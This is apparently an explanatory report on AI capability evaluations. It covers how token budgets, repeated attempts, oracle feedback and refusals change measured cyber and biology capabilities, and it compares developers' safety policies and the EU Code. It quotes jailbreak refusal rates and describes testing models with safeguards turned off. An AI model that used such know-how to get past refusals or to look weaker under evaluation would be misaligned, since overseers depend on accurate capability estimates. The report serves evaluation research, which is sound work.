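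UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post about this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the software benchmarks by about 25%. That figure and the small software gains can both be right because they cover different budget ranges. The 0.3-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro was measured between 16 and 30 million tokens, entirely above the post's range. The 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench was measured between 7.3 and 10 million, at the top of that range.

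The 25% also looks like a relative increase, not a gain of 25 points. The post doesn't specify, but the figure of about 22% it gives for the maths and academic benchmarks is close to FrontierMath's relative increase of 23% (a gain of 11.7 points, to an average of 62.5%). If the software figure is also relative, the software scores rose by roughly 13 points.

The larger figure is probably the better guide for interpreting published TerminalBench scores. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest time limit on any task, 3.3 hours, but the median limit is 15 minutes, so most published runs stop much nearer the bottom of the range.

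On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, which shows that a larger budget does not always raise scores, at least for one way of running the test. McFadyen and colleagues cannot tell whether the models had reached the limit of their medical knowledge, or whether the scaffold or the grading held them back. On The Last Ones, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably levelled off because it could not get any further, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, probably did so because it had already completed most of the steps.

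### Runs that end before the budget does

A higher token limit does not help an agent that has already stopped making progress. Without oracle feedback, more than nine in ten runs on every main benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. On TerminalBench, 34.5% of runs used up their tokens, which fits with its curves still rising at the limit.

Agents have given up in other tests as well. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and classified 16 as premature abandonment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, one agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and did not change course again, although it had 110 hours left. According to a note beside GPT-5.5's result on PostTrainBench, a test of how well agents can train other models, someone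 had to prompt the agent to continue each time it stopped early.

An evaluator who raises the budget and sees no change in performance should check how the runs ended. If the agent stopped by itself, the evaluator can add a general instruction to continue, which is the kind of small fix that METR's elicitation guidelines call for. The lack of change is good evidence about the agent's ability only if the agent kept working and still failed.

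### How the budget changes time horizons

A model's time horizon depends on its success rate at tasks of different lengths, so anything that cuts off long tasks will shorten it. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve that can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the horizon at a 50% success rate, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and β is 0.86, the model has a 64% chance at a one-hour task and an 80% chance at a 24-minute task, so its 80% horizon is 24 minutes. Across the models in the study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

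UK AISI applies the method to its security exercises and uses the 80% level. It timed human experts on over a third of the exercises and relies on experts' time estimates for the rest. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), UK AISI says it limits each run to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and accepts that this understates what models can do.

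In the July post, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

The reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. For 211 software tasks and 78 security exercises, AISI compared the time a person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. The token count rose in proportion to human time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. An hour-long task typically takes millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions, although individual tasks vary a lot. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore doesn't affect short tasks but stops many long ones before the agent could have finished.

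A long task may justify a large compute budget. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more because a task is longer from spending more relative to what a person would charge for the same work. If the tokens needed grow as task length raised to a power of 1.0 or less, the number per hour of human work stays level or falls as tasks get longer. An evaluator who sets the same budget for every task allows less compute per hour of human work on longer tasks.

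Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so progress looked faster at the larger budget. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every four months at the small budget, they would double every two and a half months at the large one. A small fixed budget keeps results comparable, as UK AISI intended, but a government that relied on it would underestimate both what models can do and how fast they are improving.

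The 14-hour estimate is much less certain than the direction of the change. The longest exercise in May took a person 12 hours, so the estimate is outside the range of the test. Only six exercises took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million. AISI wrote at the time that without the limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has the same problem with software tasks and describes its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

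A sevenfold increase is also hard to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 software tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If security tasks behave similarly, an increase from 2 hours to 14 hours is a larger improvement than one from 2 minutes to 14 minutes.

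The simulation The Last Ones gives more direct evidence because the results don't depend on a fitted curve. No model that UK AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In an earlier paper on this simulation and a second one, UK AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, and that the person running the test needed no particular skill to get them.

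A better model can improve results even more than a bigger budget. At a fixed 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. UK AISI has since built harder simulations with stronger security. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models, with their safeguards off, solved the hardest of these in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models in McFadyen and colleagues' study are now well behind the best, so its exact figures describe an earlier generation.

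### Estimating what an untested budget would add

On the security exercises, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens multiplies the budget by 20, so an equal further gain would require multiplying it by 20 again, to a billion tokens per run. One model has already had a budget that large on Epoch AI's MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch.

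At 50 million tokens, a run still cost only about $10 on average and at most $60, so five attempts at each of 71 exercises would cost a modest $3,550 or so per model. About 8% of the exercises were solved only with budgets between 10 and 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as failures.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the remaining runs have failed irrecoverably. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants value for money. It's too small for an evaluator who wants to rule out a capability, because larger budgets still produce more successes, though at a higher cost.

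Evaluators would save money if they could use cheap runs to predict how a model performs with larger compute budgets. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that runs cut off at 1 million tokens are enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But new models also solve tasks that no earlier model could, and these were hard to predict. That is a serious gap for dangerous capability evaluations, because those tasks may include the one that matters.

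Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, notes that some recent models keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they ever did in training. Evaluators therefore can't predict where such a model's performance will level off from the largest amount of compute it used on a task in training.

### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator with a budget of 10 million tokens for a task can use them all in one run or divide them among ten. UK AISI calls these serial and parallel use of compute. If a task needs 4 million tokens of connected work, one long run may finish it, while ten runs of 1 million each will all end too early. If the task needs only 50,000 tokens and some luck, ten separate runs are more likely to succeed.

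For independent attempts with the same chance of success *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and a 95% chance in 60. A 5% success rate is therefore not reassuring when one success is enough to cause harm.

The formula is easy to misuse because *p* must be the chance of success on one particular task, not an average over many. METR found that on tasks taking people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success on each mixed task is 50%, its average across all the tasks is also 50%. Within five attempts it would solve about 66% of the tasks, because more attempts don't help with the third it always fails. Putting the 50% average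 into the formula would instead give 97%.

Attempts also stop being independent when something changes between them. Later attempts are less likely to succeed if the target's owner notices the first one and fixes the weakness, and more likely to succeed if the attacker learns from each failure.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs that together used as many tokens, and counted the short runs as solving a task if any of the ten succeeded.

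| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten short runs start to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Fresh starts helped most on questions that a model can answer in one go. On the other three benchmarks, the agent builds up its work step by step, and dividing the budget helped only near the limit. Jorgensen and colleagues offer an explanation based on agent tasks. A model tends to use a similar number of tokens each time it solves a given task, so a run that stops well below that number is unlikely to succeed, however often the evaluator repeats it.

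The HealthBench figure may be too high. For this comparison, an answer counted as a success if it scored at least 0.38, and the grading model was often wrong by 0.2 or more in either direction. Such errors would cancel out in an average, and McFadyen and colleagues argue that they cancel out here too, but counting any success among ten attempts gives the tested model ten chances at a generous grade.

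Newer models gained less from fresh starts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. But the gains from a single long run slow at large budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rates results by Elo, the system used to rank chess players, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Independent attempts gain 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten attempts beats one further attempt ten times out of eleven. At small budgets, several agents gained faster than this within a single run, but with all the benchmarks combined, every agent was gaining more slowly than this by the largest budgets. An evaluator with a very large budget should probably divide it among several long runs.

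Some published gains mix the effect of a larger budget with the effect of extra attempts. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated that GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about three hours on cyber tasks with 2 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the same research, reports that rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with 10 million tokens raised its horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. But the reruns gave the model a second attempt as well as a larger budget. On a task with a 50% chance of success, a second attempt with the old budget would have raised that chance to 75%.

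### Whether oracle feedback rewards guessing

An agent that learns whether each answer is right can sometimes pass a test by guessing, without the ability the test is meant to measure. With 999 submissions per run, for example, it could count up from 000 and find any three-digit code except 999. McFadyen and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

Even so, feedback made a large difference on that benchmark. Letting models resubmit after their first answer added 25.2 points with oracle feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded.

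The gains from larger budgets follow the same pattern. Humanity's Last Exam scores rose by 15.5 points beyond the usual budget with feedback and 8.3 without, so nearly half of the larger gain may depend on models being told the answer is wrong. FrontierMath scores rose by 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without. The objection about feedback barely applies there, and the models do seem to have turned extra computation into correct solutions.

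The scoring still helped runs without feedback, because it counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct. This amounts to using the answer key to pick the best submission afterwards, whereas a user would have to choose one without the key. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

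Many submissions also give the grader more chances to accept an incorrect answer. If it does so with probability *q*, the chance of at least one false success in *k* independent submissions is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. On Humanity's Last Exam, a check against two stronger models found one wrong acceptance among 2,186 incorrect answers, or about 0.05%. At that rate, the chance of a false success is 0.5% over ten submissions and 4.9% over a hundred, too little to explain the gains.

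The cyber results are harder to assess because UK AISI collected them only with oracle feedback, so nobody can separate its effect from the results. Guessing is still unlikely to explain them. To pass one of the short exercises, an agent has to submit a piece of hidden text that it would normally see only after getting into the system. On The Last Ones, it has to reach the steps themselves.

Real attackers often get this kind of feedback too. Wei and colleagues argue that adversaries can easily improve cyber agents partly because reliable checks let them try something, see whether it worked and try again. In research quoted by METR, Brown and colleagues found that with automatic checking, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew over four orders of magnitude. Without automatic checking, common methods for choosing among the answers stopped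 improving after several hundred attempts.

Feedback comes much more slowly in laboratory work. Someone who follows a model's advice may wait days or weeks to learn that a step was wrong, so a test of that advice should withhold feedback and score the model's final answer.

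## What developers, government institutes and rules require

Developers choose most test conditions themselves, under safety policies they also write. OpenAI's policy is fairly specific about elicitation, Google DeepMind's has a general aim, and the current version of Anthropic's has no rule on it. The most detailed official text is a European code that companies can sign to show they comply with the law.

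### What the three companies promise

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, comes closest to the position that evaluators should remove limits. OpenAI aims to estimate the most that the attacker in its threat model could get an AI system to do. It tests with the most capable settings, the best scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It also takes into account the access people will have, and trains the model further if it plans to publish the weights, as it did with gpt-oss.

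In a passage quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. OpenAI sets no numerical margin for later improvements. It plans to run automated tests often and more rigorous "Deep Dives" less often, so readers need to know which kind of test produced a result. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

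Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, is less specific. The company seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", where inference compute is the computing a model uses while it works. "Appropriate" could mean a budget of 1 million tokens or 100 million. The company aims to test the kind of system that people would probably build with the model for a given threat, which is closer to matching deployment than to removing every limit.

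Google DeepMind first assesses the risk a model would pose without safeguards, then how far the safeguards reduce it. Testers need some way around refusals for the first assessment, although Google DeepMind's framework does not expressly call for a model without refusals.

To allow for improvement, Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn it before a model reaches a capability threshold. It says others may put much more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than it puts into assessing risk. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect outsiders to try harder than its own staff. To judge a model's ability at AI research, it may also use evidence of how much AI is speeding up its own work.

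After a model's first release, Google DeepMind fully reassesses a later version only if it is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the case for accepting the risk. This rule responds to changes in the model *M* but not in the conditions *C*, so a better scaffold is not in itself a reason to repeat a test. The company may test more often when progress is fast, and it monitors models after release. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the update an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

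Anthropic used to have numerical rules. Its first policy, from September 2023, set aside 1% of compute for elicitation and required a sixfold buffer below each threshold, measured in effective compute, which combines the computing used in training with improvements in training methods. Anthropic repeated its tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model that came just short of the warning level could grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the threshold by a factor of 1.5 (6/4).

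In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both numbers with general requirements. Testers had to match the effort expected of attackers and estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. The company explained that specific methods can become outdated and the science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

Anthropic also disclosed that month that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low and began to track such gaps, which the numerical rules had not prevented. Time pressure may have contributed to them, since Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

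Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy has no rule on elicitation, refusals or scaffolds. Instead, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its evaluations, their results and its reasoning. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. It concedes that, with this flexibility, developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

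An outside reviewer could object to a badly run test, and Anthropic wants reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead. But its policy guarantees a full external review only when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases.

### Limits written into the thresholds

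A policy with no rule on test budgets can still include a cost limit in how it defines a threshold. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. (A dramatic acceleration of AI progress would also meet it.) A model meets Google DeepMind's equivalent threshold if it can do the work of any of the company's AI research teams at "approximately comparable" cost.

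Suppose a team costs $10,000 a day and an AI system could do the same work for $40,000 a day. The system would satisfy Anthropic's cost condition but probably not Google DeepMind's. If it needed $500,000 a day, it would satisfy neither, even though a test with an unlimited budget would show that it could do the work. Evaluators therefore have to record what each success cost so that others can compare the result with the threshold.

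The definitions also set the baseline for measuring a model's contribution. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind compares with a world that has no generative AI. A fixed baseline keeps small increases from one model to the next from adding up unnoticed. However, Google DeepMind may consider what other public models can already do when it later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the baseline can still shift at that stage.

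Policies also differ in how they treat inconclusive tests. OpenAI acted on Astra because it could not rule out a critical capability, relying on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026). Under that standard, a tight test limit leads to more caution, because a failure that the limit may have caused does not rule out the capability. If a developer acts only after a test has demonstrated a capability, the same limit makes the developer more likely to release a dangerous model without stronger safeguards.

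In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold its policy then set for AI research. Its tests could no longer show whether the model had done so, and Anthropic relied on a kind of judgement it called more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

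### Legal duties and official guidance

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. The Act does not set a token budget or specify a scaffold. The details are in the safety chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. A provider that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

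Signatories of the Code promise state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. The Code mentions adjusting compute, rate limits, scaffolds, tools and prompts, and training the model further. At a minimum, testers must match what the relevant malicious users could realistically get out of the model, and the scaffolds and tools that people are likely to use with it. If ordinary customers have a better coding scaffold than a lone criminal would build, testers must use one at least as good as the customers'.

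The Code also requires safety margins that allow for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test, though it gives no number. After release, signatories must give suitable outside evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, if one exists.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, regulates disclosure more than testing. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, but they choose the test conditions. If a company promises only "appropriate" scaffolding, the promise is enforceable, but a regulator would have trouble showing that the company had broken it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

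The companies' main safety policies cover only part of what they have promised regulators. OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the California law and the European Code. Anthropic also addresses the California law in a separate document. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no elicitation rule, but Anthropic must still do what it agreed to in the Code.

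Federal guidance in the United States is voluntary. The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from January 2025, takes what CSIS calls a marginal-risk approach, which measures risk by what a model adds to the tools an actor already has. The International Network followed NIST's January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks when it named its aims for a test protocol. CSIS recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's AI centre, work with other agencies on protocols for particular actors. These would compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model.

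UK AISI's elicitation protocol applies to the institute's own experiments and does not bind developers. It aims to find the upper limit of a model's abilities. Its checklist requires researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures and try every prompting technique that might help. They must also keep test answers out of the material they use to improve prompts and scaffolds, and report techniques that failed as well as those that worked. The institute thinks elicitation might help forecast what future models can do, because a task that takes an elaborate scaffold today may become easy later.

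The table compares the documents that say most about elicitation.

| Document | Maximum elicitation | Model without refusals | Scaffold | Later improvements | Realistic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 (voluntary) | Yes, for the attacker in the threat model | Yes, almost none | Best available | Result treated as a lower bound | Effort matched to the access attackers will have |
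| Anthropic, July 2026 (voluntary) | No rule | No rule | No rule | No fixed margin | Attackers' resources form part of some thresholds |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 (voluntary) | "Appropriate" effort | Not explicit | "Appropriate", none named | Alert thresholds | Systems likely to be built for the threat |
| EU Code, July 2025 (voluntary way to meet a legal duty) | State of the art | Version with fewest safeguards for outside evaluators | At least equal to expected use | Safety margin, no number | Malicious users and expected use |
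| UK AISI protocol, undated (internal practice) | Yes | Not specified | Well designed, none named | Used for forecasting | Varies with the malicious user |

None of the five sets a token budget or a number of attempts. Both changed results substantially in UK AISI's experiments, so two developers could follow the same rule and reach different conclusions about the same model.

### Cyber tests of recent models

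Developers describe a model and its tests in a document called a system card, and outside evaluators sometimes publish their own results. Irregular, the security company that studied token budgets with UK AISI, tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates for several kinds of individual challenge. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 85%. On evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

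The test limits matter a great deal for the evasion score, which could reflect either those limits or a real weakness in both models. Looser limits could not raise the two perfect scores.

Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI still placed the model at its Critical level, which concerns attacks on many well-defended systems. The two judgments can both be right because a system can be well defended without being fully hardened. If OpenAI had relied only on the failures against hardened targets, it might have placed Astra below the Critical level.

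Refusals can distort such comparisons even more. In a post about Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If an attack took five such requests, each with the same independent chance of getting through, all five would get through about 1.2% of the time with Sol (0.41⁵) and 0.0004% with Astra (0.085⁵). A test with refusals switched on would make Astra look almost harmless beside Sol, even though Astra is the more capable attacker. UK AISI avoided this problem by testing GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards off.

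Anthropic releases the same underlying model in two versions. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Testing Mythos therefore gives a better estimate of the model's ability, while testing Fable gives a better estimate of what an ordinary customer could do. Mythos still has some safeguards, so refusals could lower its score too.

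Anthropic reports in its system card for the previous versions, dated 1 September 2026, that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the cyber evaluations, including one based on the Firefox browser. The size of that lead doesn't reflect ability alone unless the two models ran with equivalent safeguards, budgets and scaffolds.

System cards can also change after publication. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and six days later expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, which examine how a model chooses to behave. The revision added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

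### A 16-hour exercise and a biology threshold

Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.2 and biological weapons shows how a test limit can affect a threshold judgement. The threshold, CB-2, concerns new biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from the few hundred or so leading experts. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes. The team would have to be able to complete the whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it.

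To help judge this, Anthropic had people use Mythos 5.2 in two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants, who were given 16 hours. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review published on 11 November, quotes the main results from the system card. No report has so far scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided the model had not crossed the threshold.

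Other results suggest that the model helped a great deal. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 days is 7.5 times the 16 hours participants had. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other scenario.

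These comparisons rest on people's estimates of what they or others could have done. The quoted results include no group that worked without the model. They also leave unclear which other tools people imagined using instead. Anthropic's policy suggests a comparison with the AI models of 2023, and someone who pictured those would credit Mythos with more than someone who pictured working with Opus 5.5. The passages Mowshowitz quotes give no token budget, list of tools or number of attempts.

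The low feasibility scores have at least three possible explanations. One is the model's weakness. Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research of only superficial relevance or treating a minor variation on existing work as new. Another is the time limit, since a real team of this kind could work for months. A third is that teams had significant problems with the tools and the product they used. Anthropic says these problems were not necessarily due to the model's ability. Under METR's guidelines, failures caused by faulty tools would count as spurious.

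Anthropic's decision may well be correct, and Mowshowitz agrees with it. More time would not necessarily improve poor judgement about what is new or important, and a long project built on a bad idea could waste more money. But the threshold is about what a team can do with the model, and skilled people with several months could check its suggestions and discard the bad ones. A team of bacteriophage experts submitted the highest-rated report, which is some evidence that users' expertise matters. So the exercise is much better evidence about what people can do with the model in two working days than about the kind of project the threshold describes.

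Anthropic could test the effect of the limit by repairing the tools and giving some of the teams 160 hours, about a working month. If feasibility stayed at 3 or below, the model's judgement would become the more likely explanation. If it rose to 7, the 16-hour result would have been badly misleading. Repeating both scenarios with all 32 participants would take 5,120 hours of work instead of 512. At $200 an hour, the rate in *STREAM*'s invented example, wages would rise from about $100,000 to about $1 million. Extending the time for only a few of the strongest teams would cost far less, and those teams are probably the most relevant to this threshold.

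A longer exercise would still need a standard for interpreting its result. Mowshowitz says Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and he doubts that this method would catch a dangerous model in advance. Anthropic could answer part of that criticism by stating beforehand which feasibility score would trigger the threshold, how long the teams would have, and which tool failures would require a rerun.

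## The case for reporting scores at several settings, with a worked decision

A 16-hour exercise is weak evidence about a project of several months, but evaluators cannot run a months-long test for every new model. Supporters of the fourth position accept that no single limit suits every purpose. They want evaluators to publish a capability curve and state which point on it is relevant to each decision.

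McFadyen and colleagues argue that both ends of such a curve matter. They treat scores at large budgets as evidence of what well-resourced actors could do, and scores at small budgets as evidence of how accessible a capability is to everyone else. Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, adds that single-number benchmarks obscure trends relevant to safety. Brown wants companies' preparedness frameworks to account for realistic use of large amounts of compute.

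### What the UK institute recommends

McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report scores over a range of budgets and to explain how the rest of the protocol fits the situation they have in mind. For example, if a test tells the model whether each answer is right, the evaluator should explain why a real user would know that too. To track progress, evaluators should compare old and new models over the same wide range of budgets.

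They also want to know why a score rises. They count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach. Suppose one model solves 30 of 100 tasks every time and never solves the others, while a second has a 30% chance on each of the 100. Both average 30%, but about 47 tasks would count as within the second model's reach. An attacker who can keep trying would have some chance against any target with the second model, but none against most targets with the first.

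AISI now tests leading models at several budgets. It also wants to establish "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets beyond which extra compute doesn't increase the number of tasks a model can complete. If a model can complete 40 tasks with 5 million tokens, 52 with 10 million, and 53 with either 20 or 40 million, the minimum is somewhere around 10 to 20 million. A low score on a smaller budget would be partly due to the token limit.

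Such a minimum would not stay valid for long. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, finds that the largest useful token budget grows over time. Evaluators would have to estimate the minimum again for new models, and probably for new scaffolds. AISI's blog does not yet have a post on specific minimums.

AISI is also developing ways to use runs with small token budgets to forecast scores at larger ones. The simplest is to extend the curve of score against tokens. If a model scores 20% with 1 million tokens, 28% with 2 million and 36% with 4 million, it gains 8 points per doubling. At that rate, four more doublings, to 64 million tokens, would bring it to 68%.

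That straight-line forecast may be too high, because *When Agents Slow Down* found that gains within a single run slow at large budgets. It may also be too low if a large budget lets the model solve a kind of task it never solved before. The forecast is therefore useful for choosing which expensive runs to pay for, but it is not enough to rule out a dangerous capability.

### The case for one fixed budget

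The rival proposal is to choose one budget, disclose it and use it for every model. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens for tracking cyber time horizons is one example.

In its review of ways to measure ability, METR notes that a score at one fixed budget is enough for most purposes if the model's score levels off at a fairly low budget. A modest budget may be more informative than a large one when the large one would let every model pass nearly everything.

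Cost also matters. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a public leaderboard whose 21,730 agent runs, across nine models and nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000. That is less than $2 per run on average, but the cost of running a single benchmark varied by four orders of magnitude. Many outside evaluators have small budgets, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

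But disclosing a budget doesn't make it sensible. In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) tested security models made by the robotics security company Alias Robotics alongside larger general models, giving each model one attempt of at most five steps at each of 171 small security tasks. Mayoral-Vilches defends this fixed budget as reproducible and comparable, unlike published figures that take the best of several attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 29.2% of the tasks, while an Alias Robotics model with only 30 billion parameters solved 40.9%. Five steps is very few, and readers cannot tell from the score whether Opus lacked the skill, ran out of steps or refused. A second score at 50 steps would help to distinguish these explanations.

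*Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on the command-line test Terminal-Bench, calls a fixed resource budget "an arbitrary operating point" that can change conclusions about which models are efficient. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) proposes a reasonable way to settle the dispute by matching the budget to the claim. Evaluators should fix the tasks, scoring and budget when claiming that one model outperforms another, and use the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably have when making claims about what a model can do.

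A fixed-budget score is also one point on a curve of scores at different budgets. An evaluator can publish the whole curve for decisions about danger and mark that point for comparisons between models.

### One model, three scores

All figures in this example are invented. A developer tests a model on simulated break-ins at small companies' networks. The developer's policy forbids release if the people who would receive the model could succeed in 50% or more of single attempts.

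| Setting | What the model gets | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like limits | A screen, a person's pace and one working day | 12% | $3 | $25 |
| Product settings | The product's tools, usage cap and safeguards | 30% | $6 | $20 |
| Large budget | The best scaffold, no refusals and 50 million tokens | 58% | $58 | $100 |

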